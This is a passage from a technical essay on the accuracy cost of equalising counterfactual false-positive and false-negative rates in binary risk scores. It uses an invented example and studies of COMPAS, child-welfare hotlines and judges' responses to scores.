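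$$V(\epsilon^+,\epsilon^-)\le\min\{\,w^-P(Y^0=1),\ w^+P(Y^0=0)\,\}.$$

The difference between this ceiling and the input score's loss is the accuracy gained by using the score rather than ignoring it. Equalising the error rates can remove all of that gain but no more, so the difference is a useful yardstick for the accuracy lost.

### The invented example from no limits to exact equality

With the same limit $e$ on both gaps and equal cost weights, the lowest loss for the invented score is

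$$V(e)=\begin{cases}0.3667-0.3556\,e & 0\le e\le 3/55\\ 0.3575-0.1875\,e & 3/55\le e\le 0.2\\ 0.32 & e\ge 0.2.\end{cases}$$

The original gaps are both 0.2 in size, so limits of 0.2 or more change nothing. Below that, the best $\theta$ removes some of group 0's high-risk labels and, under strict limits, gives some of group 1's low-risk people high-risk labels:

| Limit on both gaps | High-risk labels removed in group 0 | Low-risk labels raised in group 1 | Loss | Mistakes among 1,200 people |
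|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 0.320 | 384 |
| 0.15 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.329 | 395 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 0.339 | 407 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 1% | 0.349 | 419 |
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0.367 | 440 |

The program changes group 0's labels first because those changes add fewer mistakes. Of group 0's high-risk labels, 64 per cent are correct, so switching 100 of them at random to low-risk creates about 64 mistakes and corrects about 36, a net increase of about 27. Of group 1's low-risk labels, 79 per cent are correct, so switching 100 of them to high-risk adds a net 58 or so.

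Removing group 0's high-risk labels also narrows both gaps at first, since it lowers the group's false-positive rate and raises its false-negative rate. But the false-negative gap closes first and then opens in the other direction. At $e=3/55$ (about 0.055), the program has removed 36 per cent of group 0's high-risk labels, and the group's false-negative rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.55, against 0.50 for group 1. Removing more would push the false-negative gap over the limit. To tighten further, the program has to change some of group 1's low-risk labels to high-risk and restore some of group 0's high-risk labels, and the slope almost doubles.

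### The slope as a price

The slope is how much the loss rises for each additional unit of equality. Near exact equality, loosening both limits by one percentage point lowers the loss by 0.0036, or about four mistakes among the 1,200 people. Beyond the kink, the same change prevents about two mistakes.

The two limits can have very different effects on the loss. In the standard theory, set out in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which here is the rate at which the loss falls as that limit loosens. Near exact equality, the multiplier is 0.294 for the false-positive gap and 0.061 for the false-negative gap, which together make up the slope of 0.3556. Loosening the false-positive limit slightly would therefore reduce the loss almost five times as much as loosening the false-negative limit by the same amount. Some solvers calculate these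 rates. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis* describes how to trace the optimal value of a linear program as one bound changes and the others stay fixed.

With separate limits, the lowest loss in the example is the largest of four expressions:

$$V=\max\{\,0.3667-0.2944\,\epsilon^+-0.0611\,\epsilon^-,\;\;0.3575-0.1875\,\epsilon^+,\;\;0.3414-0.1071\,\epsilon^-,\;\;0.32\,\}.$$

Setting one limit to 0 and the other to 1 gives the cost of equalising a single error rate:

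| Error rates equalised | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3200 | 0 |
| cFNR only | 0.3414 | 0.0214 |
| cFPR only | 0.3575 | 0.0375 |
| Both | 0.3667 | 0.0467 |

Equalising both error rates loses less accuracy than the sum of the losses from equalising each separately, because removing the same high-risk labels in group 0 helps with both. Equalising one rate alone can create a new disparity in the other. To equalise only the false-positive rates, the agency removes half of group 0's high-risk labels. This lowers the group's false-positive rate to 0.2, the same as group 1's, but raises its false-negative rate to 0.65, while group 1's stays at 0.50.

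Labelling everyone low risk without using a score gives a loss of 0.4. The original score lowers that loss by 0.08, but requiring exactly equal counterfactual error rates removes 0.0467 of this improvement, or 58 per cent.

### A simulated population

Mishler and colleagues simulated a population and found the lowest possible loss for a grid of limits on the error-rate gaps. Their input score was the best possible prediction of $Y^0$ from a person's group and four covariates, so no correction could lower its loss. In their main simulation, such a score had gaps of only 0.05 and 0.04, too small to show much of a trade-off, so they changed how the covariates affect the outcome. This produced gaps of about 0.23 in the false-positive rate and 0.40 in the false-negative rate.

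The loss rose from 0.24 without limits to 0.34 under exact equality. Limiting the false-negative gap raised the loss more than limiting the false-positive gap did. The invented example showed the reverse, so an agency can't assume in advance which limit will raise the loss more.

Post-processing loses no accuracy if each limit, on false positives and on false negatives, is at least as large as the original gap in that error rate. The paper's text wrongly requires this of only one limit. In the invented example, equalising the false-negative rates reduces accuracy by 0.0214 even with no limit on false positives.

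Mishler and colleagues describe the decline in performance as never substantial, which seems generous. Ten more mistakes per 100 people is an increase of over 40 per cent. The simulation's printed parameters also imply that about 38 per cent of people have $Y^0=1$, so labelling everyone low risk would make about 38 mistakes per 100. By that measure, the original score avoids 14 mistakes and the corrected one avoids four. (This is a rough comparison, because the printed parameters do not quite reproduce the reported gaps.)

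### The COMPAS scores

Mishler and colleagues used a real risk score from ProPublica's Broward County records. They kept 5,278 defendants, 3,175 black (group 0) and 2,103 white (group 1). The outcome was reoffending of any kind within two years, and they weighted the two types of error equally.

Mishler and colleagues counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days, which gave 3,645 released defendants and 1,633 detained ones. They call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary, because Florida generally requires a bail hearing within 48 hours but a defendant may need longer to find the money. Moving the cut-off would change which defendants' $Y^0$ is treated as known.

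They always set the same limit for both gaps. A limit of 0.05 gave the solution described earlier, $\theta=(0,\,0.91,\,0.23,\,1)$. The results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

| | Original COMPAS score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.36 (0.32 to 0.41) | 0.39 (0.35 to 0.42) |
| Loss change | – | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.04) |
| cFPR, black defendants | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.49) | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.45) |
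| cFPR, white defendants | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.47) |
| cFNR, black defendants | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.40) |
| cFNR, white defendants | 0.53 (0.46 to 0.60) | 0.41 (0.35 to 0.46) |
| Gap in cFPR | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.28) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.05) |
| Gap in cFNR | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.02) |
| Share of labels changed | – | 9% |

The gaps here are differences between the group rates. Because the published table swaps its two gap labels, each interval comes from the row that fits the group rates. (The published estimates of the original gaps are 0.18 and −0.24, a difference of 0.01 in each case. The paper's text also gives 0.16 where its table has 0.18.)

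The correction changed about nine labels per 100 defendants. Roughly six of those changes created a mistake and three corrected one, for a net increase of about three mistakes. The false-positive gap also reversed, as the false-negative gap did in the invented example. White defendants who would not reoffend are now slightly more likely than black ones to be labelled high-risk.

Under exact equality (a limit of 0), the loss was about 0.40, and the correction changed just under 20 per cent of the labels. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0 roughly doubled the number of changes but added only about 0.01 to the loss. At limits above 0.24, the program left the scores essentially unchanged.

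Mishler and colleagues regard this loss of accuracy as small. It seems larger when COMPAS is compared with labelling everyone low risk. With reoffending rates of 51 per cent for black and 39 per cent for white defendants, as in Chouldechova's data, labelling everyone low risk would have a loss of about 0.46, or 46 mistakes per 100 defendants. COMPAS avoids about ten of those mistakes. It avoids three fewer under a limit of 0.05, and four fewer under exact equality. These base rates are for observed reoffending, so the true loss from labelling everyone low risk may be somewhat different.

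The statistical uncertainty is also considerable. The interval for the change in loss excludes zero, but intervals for this quantity were among the least reliable in the simulations that checked them. Mishler and colleagues also say that their conclusion depends on the identifying assumptions. They say they cannot judge, without experts on the local courts, whether four covariates are enough to make detained and released defendants comparable.

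The estimated counterfactual error rates are all within about five percentage points of the observed ones that ProPublica published. Spending more than three days in jail may have little effect on whether someone reoffends within two years. Or the four covariates may leave out most of what judges knew, so the estimates could not move far from the observed rates. Either way, this dataset is a weak test of how much the counterfactual version of the method matters.

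Cruz and Hardt left the COMPAS data out of their large comparison of fairness methods because other work had found measurement biases and label leakage in it. Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

### How a correction can lower the loss

Mishler and colleagues call this a "loss change" rather than an increase because it can be negative. The program computes loss by comparing labels with $Y^0$, but developers usually train scores to predict $Y$. A score that predicts $Y$ well can predict $Y^0$ very poorly, so post-processing can reduce the loss.

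Suppose an agency has given effective help to one group for years. Of 1,000 families in the group, 600 would have a bad outcome without help, but few of them did. A score trained on these records labels 700 families low-risk, though 400 of them would have a bad outcome without help. Changing all 700 labels to high risk would correct 400 mistakes and create 300. In the linear program, the coefficient $\beta_{a,0}$ for this group is negative, so the program would make the change even with no limits on the gaps.

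Even with such a gain, the lowest possible loss rises, or at best stays level, as the limits tighten. The gain is possible because the input score was not on the curve to begin with, so the agency could fix the score's mistakes about $Y^0$, impose the limits, and still end up with a lower loss than before. To measure how much the limits themselves raise the loss, the agency should compare the corrected score with the program's solution for limits of 1, not with the input score.

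With equal cost weights, random changes can also lower the loss only if most of the people who share a group and a label have the wrong label. If 45 per cent of the families labelled low-risk would have the bad outcome, many of the labels would be wrong, but the program could not reduce the loss by changing them. The program kept the original COMPAS labels when the limits were loose, so neither label was wrong for most of the people who had it in either group.

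### Studies that find almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reached a much more optimistic result with data from public programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such problems:

- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental-health outreach to keep them out of jail
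- choosing which apartment buildings in San José, California, to inspect for safety violations
- finding the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador, El Salvador, who were most likely to drop out
- finding 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site

Fairness here meant equal recall, which is the share of people in need who make the list, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. The original models had large disparities, with recall about 50 per cent higher for white people in the mental-health problem and a disparity as large as 250 per cent in the student data. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall while keeping the list the same length, then tested the cut-offs on later data. Disparities shrank considerably, and precision, the share of people on the list who were actually at risk, changed by no more than one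 percentage point in any of the four problems.

These problems are easier than correcting COMPAS in several ways. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised one error rate, not two, and measured it against observed outcomes. They also had a full ranking of people instead of a binary label, which is probably the most important difference. An agency with only a binary label has to change decisions at random among everyone who shares that label, including people whose label is almost certainly right. With a ranking, it can change the decisions closest to the cut-off, where a mistake is nearly as likely as a correct decision.

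In the invented example, removing 100 high-risk labels at random from group 0 added 27 mistakes. If the agency could pick 100 people with a 55 per cent chance of the bad outcome, removing their labels would create 55 mistakes and correct 45, a net increase of ten. A detailed score can therefore allow a small reduction in the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, while with a binary score accuracy usually falls as soon as the gap begins to narrow.

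In an example with detailed scores, Cruz and Hardt show that exact equality forces the program to randomise some predictions, which can leave all but one group with less accuracy than it could otherwise have. With a limit of 0.05, the best solution needs no randomisation. The number of groups also matters. In one task, predicting income from US census data, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.16 with two racial groups and 0.38 with four, so the program would have to reduce the gap more with four groups to meet the same limit.

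Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the accuracy loss could be larger under two conditions. The first is a long list, because the people near the cut-off are then less likely to be at risk, and each group's cut-off has to move further to change its recall. This remains a hypothesis, since they found no loss of precision at any length they tried for the mental-health list. The second is a model that predicts much less accurately for one group than for another.

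### Studies that find a large cost

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied a rule that detains the riskiest 30 per cent of defendants. Using the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, they trained their own model to predict violent reoffending within two years, without race as an input. For each of several fairness requirements, they then found the cut-offs for each group that prevented the most violent crime while detaining the same number of people overall.

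With a single cut-off for everyone, the rule detained 32 per cent of black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14 per cent of white ones. Removing the disparity had a noticeable cost:

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
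| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Equalising false-positive rates would replace 14 per cent of the detainees. Because detainees make up 30 per cent of all defendants, the rule would change its decision for only about eight in every 100 defendants, jailing four it would have released and releasing four it would have detained. The 7 per cent is a relative increase in one serious kind of harm, and the same result would look smaller if expressed as a change in the share of wrong decisions. The estimate also relies on observed outcomes, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept only defendants who were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years at liberty without such an arrest. These defendants may differ from the people judges detained.

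*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) covers a wider range of settings, applying Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a standard post-processing tool, in eight evaluations based on seven data sources. The accuracy loss can be calculated for five of them. For COMPAS and a US census dataset, it was at most 3.5 percentage points, close to the COMPAS result of Mishler and colleagues. For a health survey, it was between 7 and 13 points. For a law-school dataset, it was 1 point with one kind of model and almost 16 with another, although post-processing removed nearly all of the disparity in both cases.

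Most of these figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to fairness constraints. Narla discusses them mainly alongside results for independence (equal rates of positive predictions), not equalized odds. More importantly, the original models used a default cut-off, while the tool chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. When one outcome is rare, this change alone can lower ordinary accuracy substantially. In data on consumer loans, the share of borrowers that one model classified as likely defaulters rose from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent, although only 20 per cent defaulted. Narla acknowledges that the reported losses combine the effects of the change in objective and the fairness constraint, and that separating them would require another comparison that maximises balanced accuracy without the constraint.

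The same study shows that an agency can give up accuracy for a correction that doesn't narrow the gap between groups. When a model's original gap in positive predictions was above 0.2, the tool narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. When the original gap was below 0.05, the tool widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Several of the failures to narrow large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and one model's gap in error rates was 1.0 with them and about 0.3 without them. Mishler and colleagues' program has some protection against widening small gaps, because it doesn't change a score whose estimated gaps are already within the limits and whose labels are the best available, but it has no such protection against poor estimates for small groups.

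The results of these studies therefore differ partly because the studies measured different things. Mishler and Kennedy note that the size of a trade-off depends on which models are available, how the researcher defines accuracy and fairness, and how the data are distributed. Their method, which combines several models, was both fairer and more accurate than COMPAS.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property-tax assessments, argues that a trade-off is unavoidable when the most accurate model makes different errors for different groups and can't be made more accurate for the worst-off group. Equalising the groups then requires lowering accuracy for the others. Researchers have avoided this trade-off by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. A court with only a binary score and a record of each defendant's group can do neither when it applies the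 correction. If the score's labels are already the best available for each group, randomly changing them to narrow a gap will, on average, increase the number of mistakes or leave it unchanged.

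## How error costs and the use of the score change the trade-off

The losses in the previous section give false positives and false negatives equal weight, but many agencies would not. A child-welfare hotline may accept several needless investigations to avoid leaving one child in danger, while a court may think it worse to jail a harmless defendant than to release a risky one. These judgements change the size of the loss. They can also make the corrected score useless, because if one kind of error is given enough weight, the best score with equal error rates gives everyone the same label.

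### The cost ratio and the base rate

Let $r=w^+/w^-$ be the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, and let $p=P(Y^0=1)$ be the base rate across both groups. If both groups have a false-positive rate of $x$ and a true-positive rate of $y$, the loss is

$$w^+(1-p)\,x+w^-p\,(1-y).$$

On the graph of error rates, points with the same loss lie on a straight line with slope

$$r\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

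The agency wants the reachable point on the line nearest the top left corner. If false positives are costly or the bad outcome is rare, the lines are steep and the best point is (0, 0), where everyone is classified as low risk. If the lines are nearly flat, the best point is (1, 1), where everyone is classified as high risk.

In the invented example, the best common point with equal costs was (1/3, 7/12). The two edges that meet there have slopes of 1.75 and 0.625, and the point stays the best one only while the slope of the loss lines is between them. The base rate is 0.4, so that slope is $1.5r$, and the condition is

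$$0.625<1.5\,r<1.75,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac{5}{12}<r<\tfrac{7}{6}.$$

Using the corrected score is better than labelling everyone low risk only if the court considers a false positive at most slightly worse than a false negative. If the court considers it 20 per cent worse, labelling everyone low risk is already the better choice.

The reliability of the labels gives the same limits. Labelling a person high risk lowers the expected loss only if their chance of the bad outcome is above $w^+/(w^++w^-)$. Across both groups, that chance is 54 per cent for people with a corrected high-risk label and 29 per cent for people with a corrected low-risk label. At $r=7/6$ the threshold reaches 54 per cent, so flagging the people labelled high risk no longer lowers the expected loss. Below $r=5/12$ the threshold is under 29 per cent, so flagging the people labelled low risk would lower the expected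 loss too.

With the cost of a false negative fixed at 1, the results are:

| Cost of a false positive | Best labels under exact equality | Loss under exact equality | Loss with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Everyone high risk | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | The corrected score | 0.267 | 0.235 |
| 1 | The corrected score | 0.367 | 0.320 |
| 1.5 | Everyone low risk | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Everyone low risk | 0.400 | 0.400 |

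Without limits on the gaps, the score is useful in at least one group for any $r$ between 0.27 and 1.75, a much wider range. At 1.5, the unconstrained program follows the labels in group 0 and labels everyone in group 1 low risk, a combination that exact equality rules out. At the extreme ratios, requiring equality does not increase the loss, because the score is not worth using even without that requirement.

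Changing the base rate has the same effect as changing the costs. With equal costs and the same error rates, the corrected score is useful only if between 36 and 62 per cent of people have $Y^0=1$. Many outcomes are rarer than that. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, points out that if fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

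New violent crime occurred in 5 per cent of the bail cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* If the untreated rate were the same, the loss lines would have a slope of 19 at equal costs, so a fair score would have to flag future violent offenders at more than 19 times the rate of everyone else. Even if a false negative were ten times as costly as a false positive, the slope would be 1.9, still too steep for the corrected score in the invented example.

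### The collapse in Allegheny County

Mishler and colleagues found the same collapse in the more than 30,000 Allegheny County hotline calls that Coston and colleagues had studied. The data contained no risk score, so Mishler and colleagues trained one on a third of the calls to predict whether a new referral would follow if nobody investigated. They flagged the riskiest 25 per cent of calls, which is the recommended practice in that setting.

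The score was already close to fair. The gap between black and white families was −0.02 (±0.01) in the false-positive rate and 0.09 (±0.08) in the false-negative rate. Mishler and colleagues limited both gaps to 0.01, so that there would be something to correct, and solved the optimisation program for a range of cost ratios.

When false positives weighed more than about 1.5 times as much as false negatives, the program labelled almost nobody high risk. When false negatives weighed more than about twice as much as false positives, it labelled everyone high risk. Between those ratios it left the score nearly unchanged, apart from removing a few high-risk labels in one group.

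The word "almost" is needed because the limits allow a small gap. In the invented example, with limits of 0.01 and $r=1.5$, the best solution is $\theta=(0,\,0.014,\,0,\,0)$. It keeps 1.4 per cent of group 0's high-risk labels and labels everyone else low risk, so it is no more useful to an agency than giving everyone the same label.

The two ratios also imply, under the threshold rule, that roughly 60 per cent of flagged families and a third of the others would be referred again without an investigation, or about 40 per cent of all families. Mishler and colleagues give re-referral rates of only 24 per cent for black and 27 per cent for white families. Investigations may prevent many re-referrals, which would explain part of the difference, but the difference is large enough that a county should check the estimates before relying on them.

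If a county considers missing a child in danger more than twice as bad as investigating a safe family, which is hardly unusual, using the corrected score would mean investigating every call. No county has the staff to do that. An agency could add a cap on the number of high-risk labels to the optimisation program, since that number is also linear in $\theta$. The solution would then have to use the score or a lottery to choose whom to label high-risk.

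### Whether the intervention works

The cost of a false negative also depends on what the intervention would have achieved. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four types according to both potential outcomes:

| Type | Arrested if released ($Y^0$) | Arrested if given cash bail ($Y^1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 |
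| Hopeless | 1 | 1 |

A loss based on $Y^0$ alone does not distinguish between the first two types, or between the last two. It penalises releasing a "hopeless" defendant as a mistake, even though cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. Imai and colleagues propose, but do not build, scores that account for both outcomes.

This can change the answer in the invented example. Suppose the intervention would help only half of the people with $Y^0=1$, and that missing the others costs nothing. The average cost of a false negative is then halved. If the two errors had equal costs before, a false positive now costs twice as much as a false negative. That ratio of 2 is well above 7/6, so the agency should label everyone low risk. If the intervention worked better for one group, the groups would need different weights.

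Whether this matters depends on the agency's aim. Coston and colleagues distinguish scores used to find the riskiest cases from scores used to find the cases most responsive to help. Call screeners need to find the riskiest cases, but a school with too few tutors might prefer to find the students whom tutoring would help most.

### When officials change how they decide

An agency introduces a score to change its decisions, and the new decisions change the outcomes it records. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this alone can make a score's equal observed error rates unequal, while its counterfactual error rates stay the same.

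If a judge detains different people, the observed error rates can change because they depend on $Y$, but the counterfactual rates stay the same because they depend only on the score, the group and $Y^0$, which the judge's decisions don't affect.

Take the corrected score from the invented example, which has a cFPR of 0.33 and a cFNR of 0.42 in both groups. Suppose that detention prevents every arrest, and that judges detain some share of the people with high-risk labels, chosen at random, and nobody else:

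| Share of high-risk people detained | Observed FPR, group 0 | Observed FPR, group 1 | Observed FNR, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| All | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

When judges use the score most, the observed false-positive rates of the two groups come to differ by 11 percentage points, even though judges treat the labels identically in both groups. More of group 0's high-risk labels were correct, so detention makes more of them look like false positives. The observed false-negative rate reaches 100 per cent because the only people still arrested are those the score missed. An auditor using these records would conclude that the score had become unfair and worthless.

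Mishler and Dalmasso give a similar example with loans, where the score predicts whether an applicant will become a homeowner. The score is pure noise, so its error rates start out equal for both sexes. Lenders then approve more of the applicants with positive predictions in one group, and the loans help them buy homes. With the example's parameters, approving all the applicants with positive predictions in that group would cut its observed false-positive rate from 0.31 to about 0.14, while the other group's would stay at 0.31.

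Stable counterfactual error rates depend on a stable population. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that people's features, scores and potential outcomes have the same joint distribution before and after the score comes into use. If there is no limit on how the population can change, every error rate can change too.

For instance, suppose that a quarter of the people in group 1 with $Y^0=0$ are under 25, and that the original score labels half of them high risk but only 10 per cent of the older people. The group's cFPR is then 0.2, as in the example. If police begin to arrest more young people and the share under 25 rises to a half, the cFPR becomes 0.3. The agency's table of probabilities still changes one in six low-risk labels to high, so the corrected rate rises from 0.33 to 0.42, and a gap of eight percentage points opens between the groups with the same score and table. A change in the base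 rate can also move the loss lines outside the range where the corrected score is useful. An agency therefore has to re-estimate the table when the people it assesses change, but not merely because judges have become stricter.

### From fair scores to fair decisions

Mishler and colleagues favour equalized odds because it can make decisions fair as well as scores, in the sense that $D\perp A\mid Y^0$.

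Suppose an official decides according to some rule $D=f(S,U)$, where $S$ is the score the official sees and $U$ is everything else the official considers. Two conditions are enough for a fair decision:

$$S\perp A\mid Y^0\qquad\text{and}\qquad U\perp(S,A)\mid Y^0.$$

The first is counterfactual equalized odds. To see why they suffice, write the joint distribution of $S$ and $U$ as a product:

$$\begin{aligned}P(S=s,U=u\mid A=a,Y^0=y)&=P(U=u\mid S=s,A=a,Y^0=y)\,P(S=s\mid A=a,Y^0=y)\\&=P(U=u\mid Y^0=y)\,P(S=s\mid Y^0=y).\end{aligned}$$

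The second line uses one condition for each factor and does not contain $a$, so the pair $(S,U)$ has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same $Y^0$. The same is true of any decision based on that pair. The second condition is stronger than necessary. The proof also works if $U$ is related to the score, as long as $U$ is unrelated to group among people with the same score and the same $Y^0$.

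The official's rule must also not depend on group membership. If a judge is harsher to one group at the same score and with the same other information, even a fair score does not ensure fair decisions.

Even an even-handed official can break it, because the other information may differ by group. Suppose a judge detains everyone with a high-risk label except people with a steady job. Consider only the people with $Y^0=0$, and suppose that within each group employment is unrelated to the score. The table gives the share of them whom the judge detains:

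| Share with a steady job (group 0, group 1) | Score | Group 0 detained | Group 1 detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 60% | Original | 28% | 8% |
| 30%, 60% | Corrected | 23% | 13% |
| 60%, 20% | Original | 16% | 16% |
| 60%, 20% | Corrected | 13% | 27% |

In the first case, the correction only halves the gap in detention rates. In the second, the judge's attention to jobs happens to offset the score's bias, so detention rates are equal before the correction. Equalising the score's error rates then creates a gap of 13 percentage points.

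The gap in decisions can exceed the gap in the score by less when officials follow the score closely. If an official's decision differs from the label for a share $\delta$ of the people with $Y^0=0$ in each group, the excess is at most $2\delta$. How useful this bound is in practice depends on how often real officials depart from their scores.

### How judges and call screeners respond

Judges often depart from the recommendations they are given. In the Dane County trial, researchers randomly chose the cases in which one judge saw the recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of interim data on 1,891 first arrests found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. If the judge departed from the recommendation in a quarter of cases involving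 safe people of each race, a perfectly equalised recommendation would guarantee only that the gap in decisions between safe people of the two races was no more than 50 percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also measured whether seeing the recommendation improved the judge's decisions, using $Y^0$ as the standard. They did not need to assume that the records contained everything the judge knew. The records show how many released people went on to offend, which gives the false negatives directly. They don't show how many people given cash bail were safe, meaning they would not have offended if released. But random assignment makes the total number of safe people about the same with and without the recommendation, so if the judge releases fewer of them, more must have received cash bail. The recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error, overall or for white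 and non-white defendants separately.

Imai and colleagues report a larger trial of the same instrument in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided on papers alone, without a hearing. When the instrument recommended release without cash bail, showing judges the recommendation raised the share of cases in which they ordered it from 20 to 28 per cent, but they still imposed cash bail in most of these cases. The Utah judges were harsher than the recommendation, unlike the Dane County judge, who was more lenient.

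Equalising the error rates exactly in the invented example changes 126 of 1,200 labels. If changing a label altered the decision 8 per cent of the time, as showing a release recommendation did in Utah, only about ten people would be treated differently. Both the gain in fairness and the loss of accuracy would be far smaller in the decisions than in the score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly find, in a review of the wider literature, that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help. Judges may respond to facts that no instrument records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and also to irrelevant ones, such as their own fatigue.

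Sentencing in Virginia shows how such departures can differ by group. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that higher scores led to longer sentences but judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants, so leniency towards the young would affect the two groups differently, much as attention to jobs did in the invented case. The Virginia judges also used the scores less over time.

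Call screeners responded in a more complicated way. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home, and they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

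The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Yet hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 per cent (just short of the usual standard for significance), and a broader index of harm also fell. The workers' notes suggest that having a family's history summarised in one number left the teams more time to consider the current allegation, which the score did not cover. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have added little.

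The score may also have reduced a racial disparity. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when teams had the score. The finding rests on only 170 black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups that Grimon and Mills compared, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

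This trial is encouraging for the use of risk scores, but less so for equalising their error rates by randomly changing labels. The workers benefited from combining an informative score with their own knowledge, and random changes make a score less informative. None of these trials tested a score with randomly changed labels. Officials who learned that a label might have been changed at random could reasonably give it less weight.

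### Constraining the decision itself

Another approach applies the fairness requirement to the decision. Policy learning uses past data to find a rule that assigns each person a probability of intervention and maximises some benefit. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two fairness aims. Action fairness means that people with the same recorded features $x$ have the same chance of the intervention in both groups. Outcome fairness means that they can also expect the same benefit from the policy.

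The two aims are not always compatible. Let $g_1$ be the amount by which group 1's expected benefit exceeds group 0's when both get the intervention, and $g_0$ the same difference when neither does. If everyone with features $x$ gets the intervention with probability $q$, the groups differ by

$$q\,g_1+(1-q)\,g_0,$$

which is zero at $q=g_0/(g_0-g_1)$. This is a valid probability only if $g_0$ and $g_1$ have opposite signs. Suppose that group 0 does better by 0.1 with a place on a training course and group 1 does better by 0.2 without one. Admitting two-thirds of applicants from each group by lottery then makes their expected benefits equal. If one group does better either way, no rule satisfies both aims.

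When exact fairness is impossible, Bian and colleagues look for policies that cannot be made fairer in one sense without becoming less fair in the other. They then choose the one with the greatest benefit. They tried this on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, with a cap on admissions:

| Policy | Share expected to work in start-ups | Unfairness of admission | Unfairness of outcome |
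|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit, no fairness aims | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Both fairness aims | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Fair admission only (an earlier method) | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The unfairness columns show average squared differences between men and women. The new method gave up very little benefit, but the earlier method's policy was fairer in both senses, so by these estimates the new method did not find one of the fairest policies. The new method allows some slack for estimation error, and that slack can matter with so few applicants. In a second test, on Belgian motor insurance with partly simulated premiums, the new method cut the two measures of unfairness from 0.33 to 0.03 and from 1.14 to 0.18, while the insurer's estimated return fell from −9.38 to −10.16.

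These definitions compare people with the same features, not people with the same $Y^0$, so they do not guarantee fair decisions in Mishler's sense. The judge who releases people with steady jobs satisfies action fairness, because everyone with the same label and job status gets the same decision. Even with the corrected score, that judge detained 23 per cent of safe people in one group and 13 per cent in the other.

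A learned policy also has to be followed to have its intended effect, but courts and child-welfare agencies usually leave the decision to a person. Grimon and Mills could not include a group of cases decided by the algorithm alone because this was legally and practically infeasible. They estimate that workers with access to the score did better than the algorithm alone would have. Where officials can override the policy, it is only a recommendation, so fair recommendations may again lead to unfair decisions.

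An agency that knows how its officials respond could allow for this in the original linear program. Let $k_{a,s}$ be the share of people in group $a$ with $Y^0=0$ and reported label $s$ whom officials detain. Then

$$P(D=1\mid Y^0=0,A=a)=k_{a,0}+(k_{a,1}-k_{a,0})\,\text{cFPR}(S_\theta,a),$$

which is still linear in $\theta$ if the shares stay fixed, so the program can limit the gap in detention itself. For the judge who considers jobs, in the first case above, equal detention would require group 1 to have a false-positive rate 1.75 times as high as group 0's. The score would have to be unfair for the decisions to be fair.

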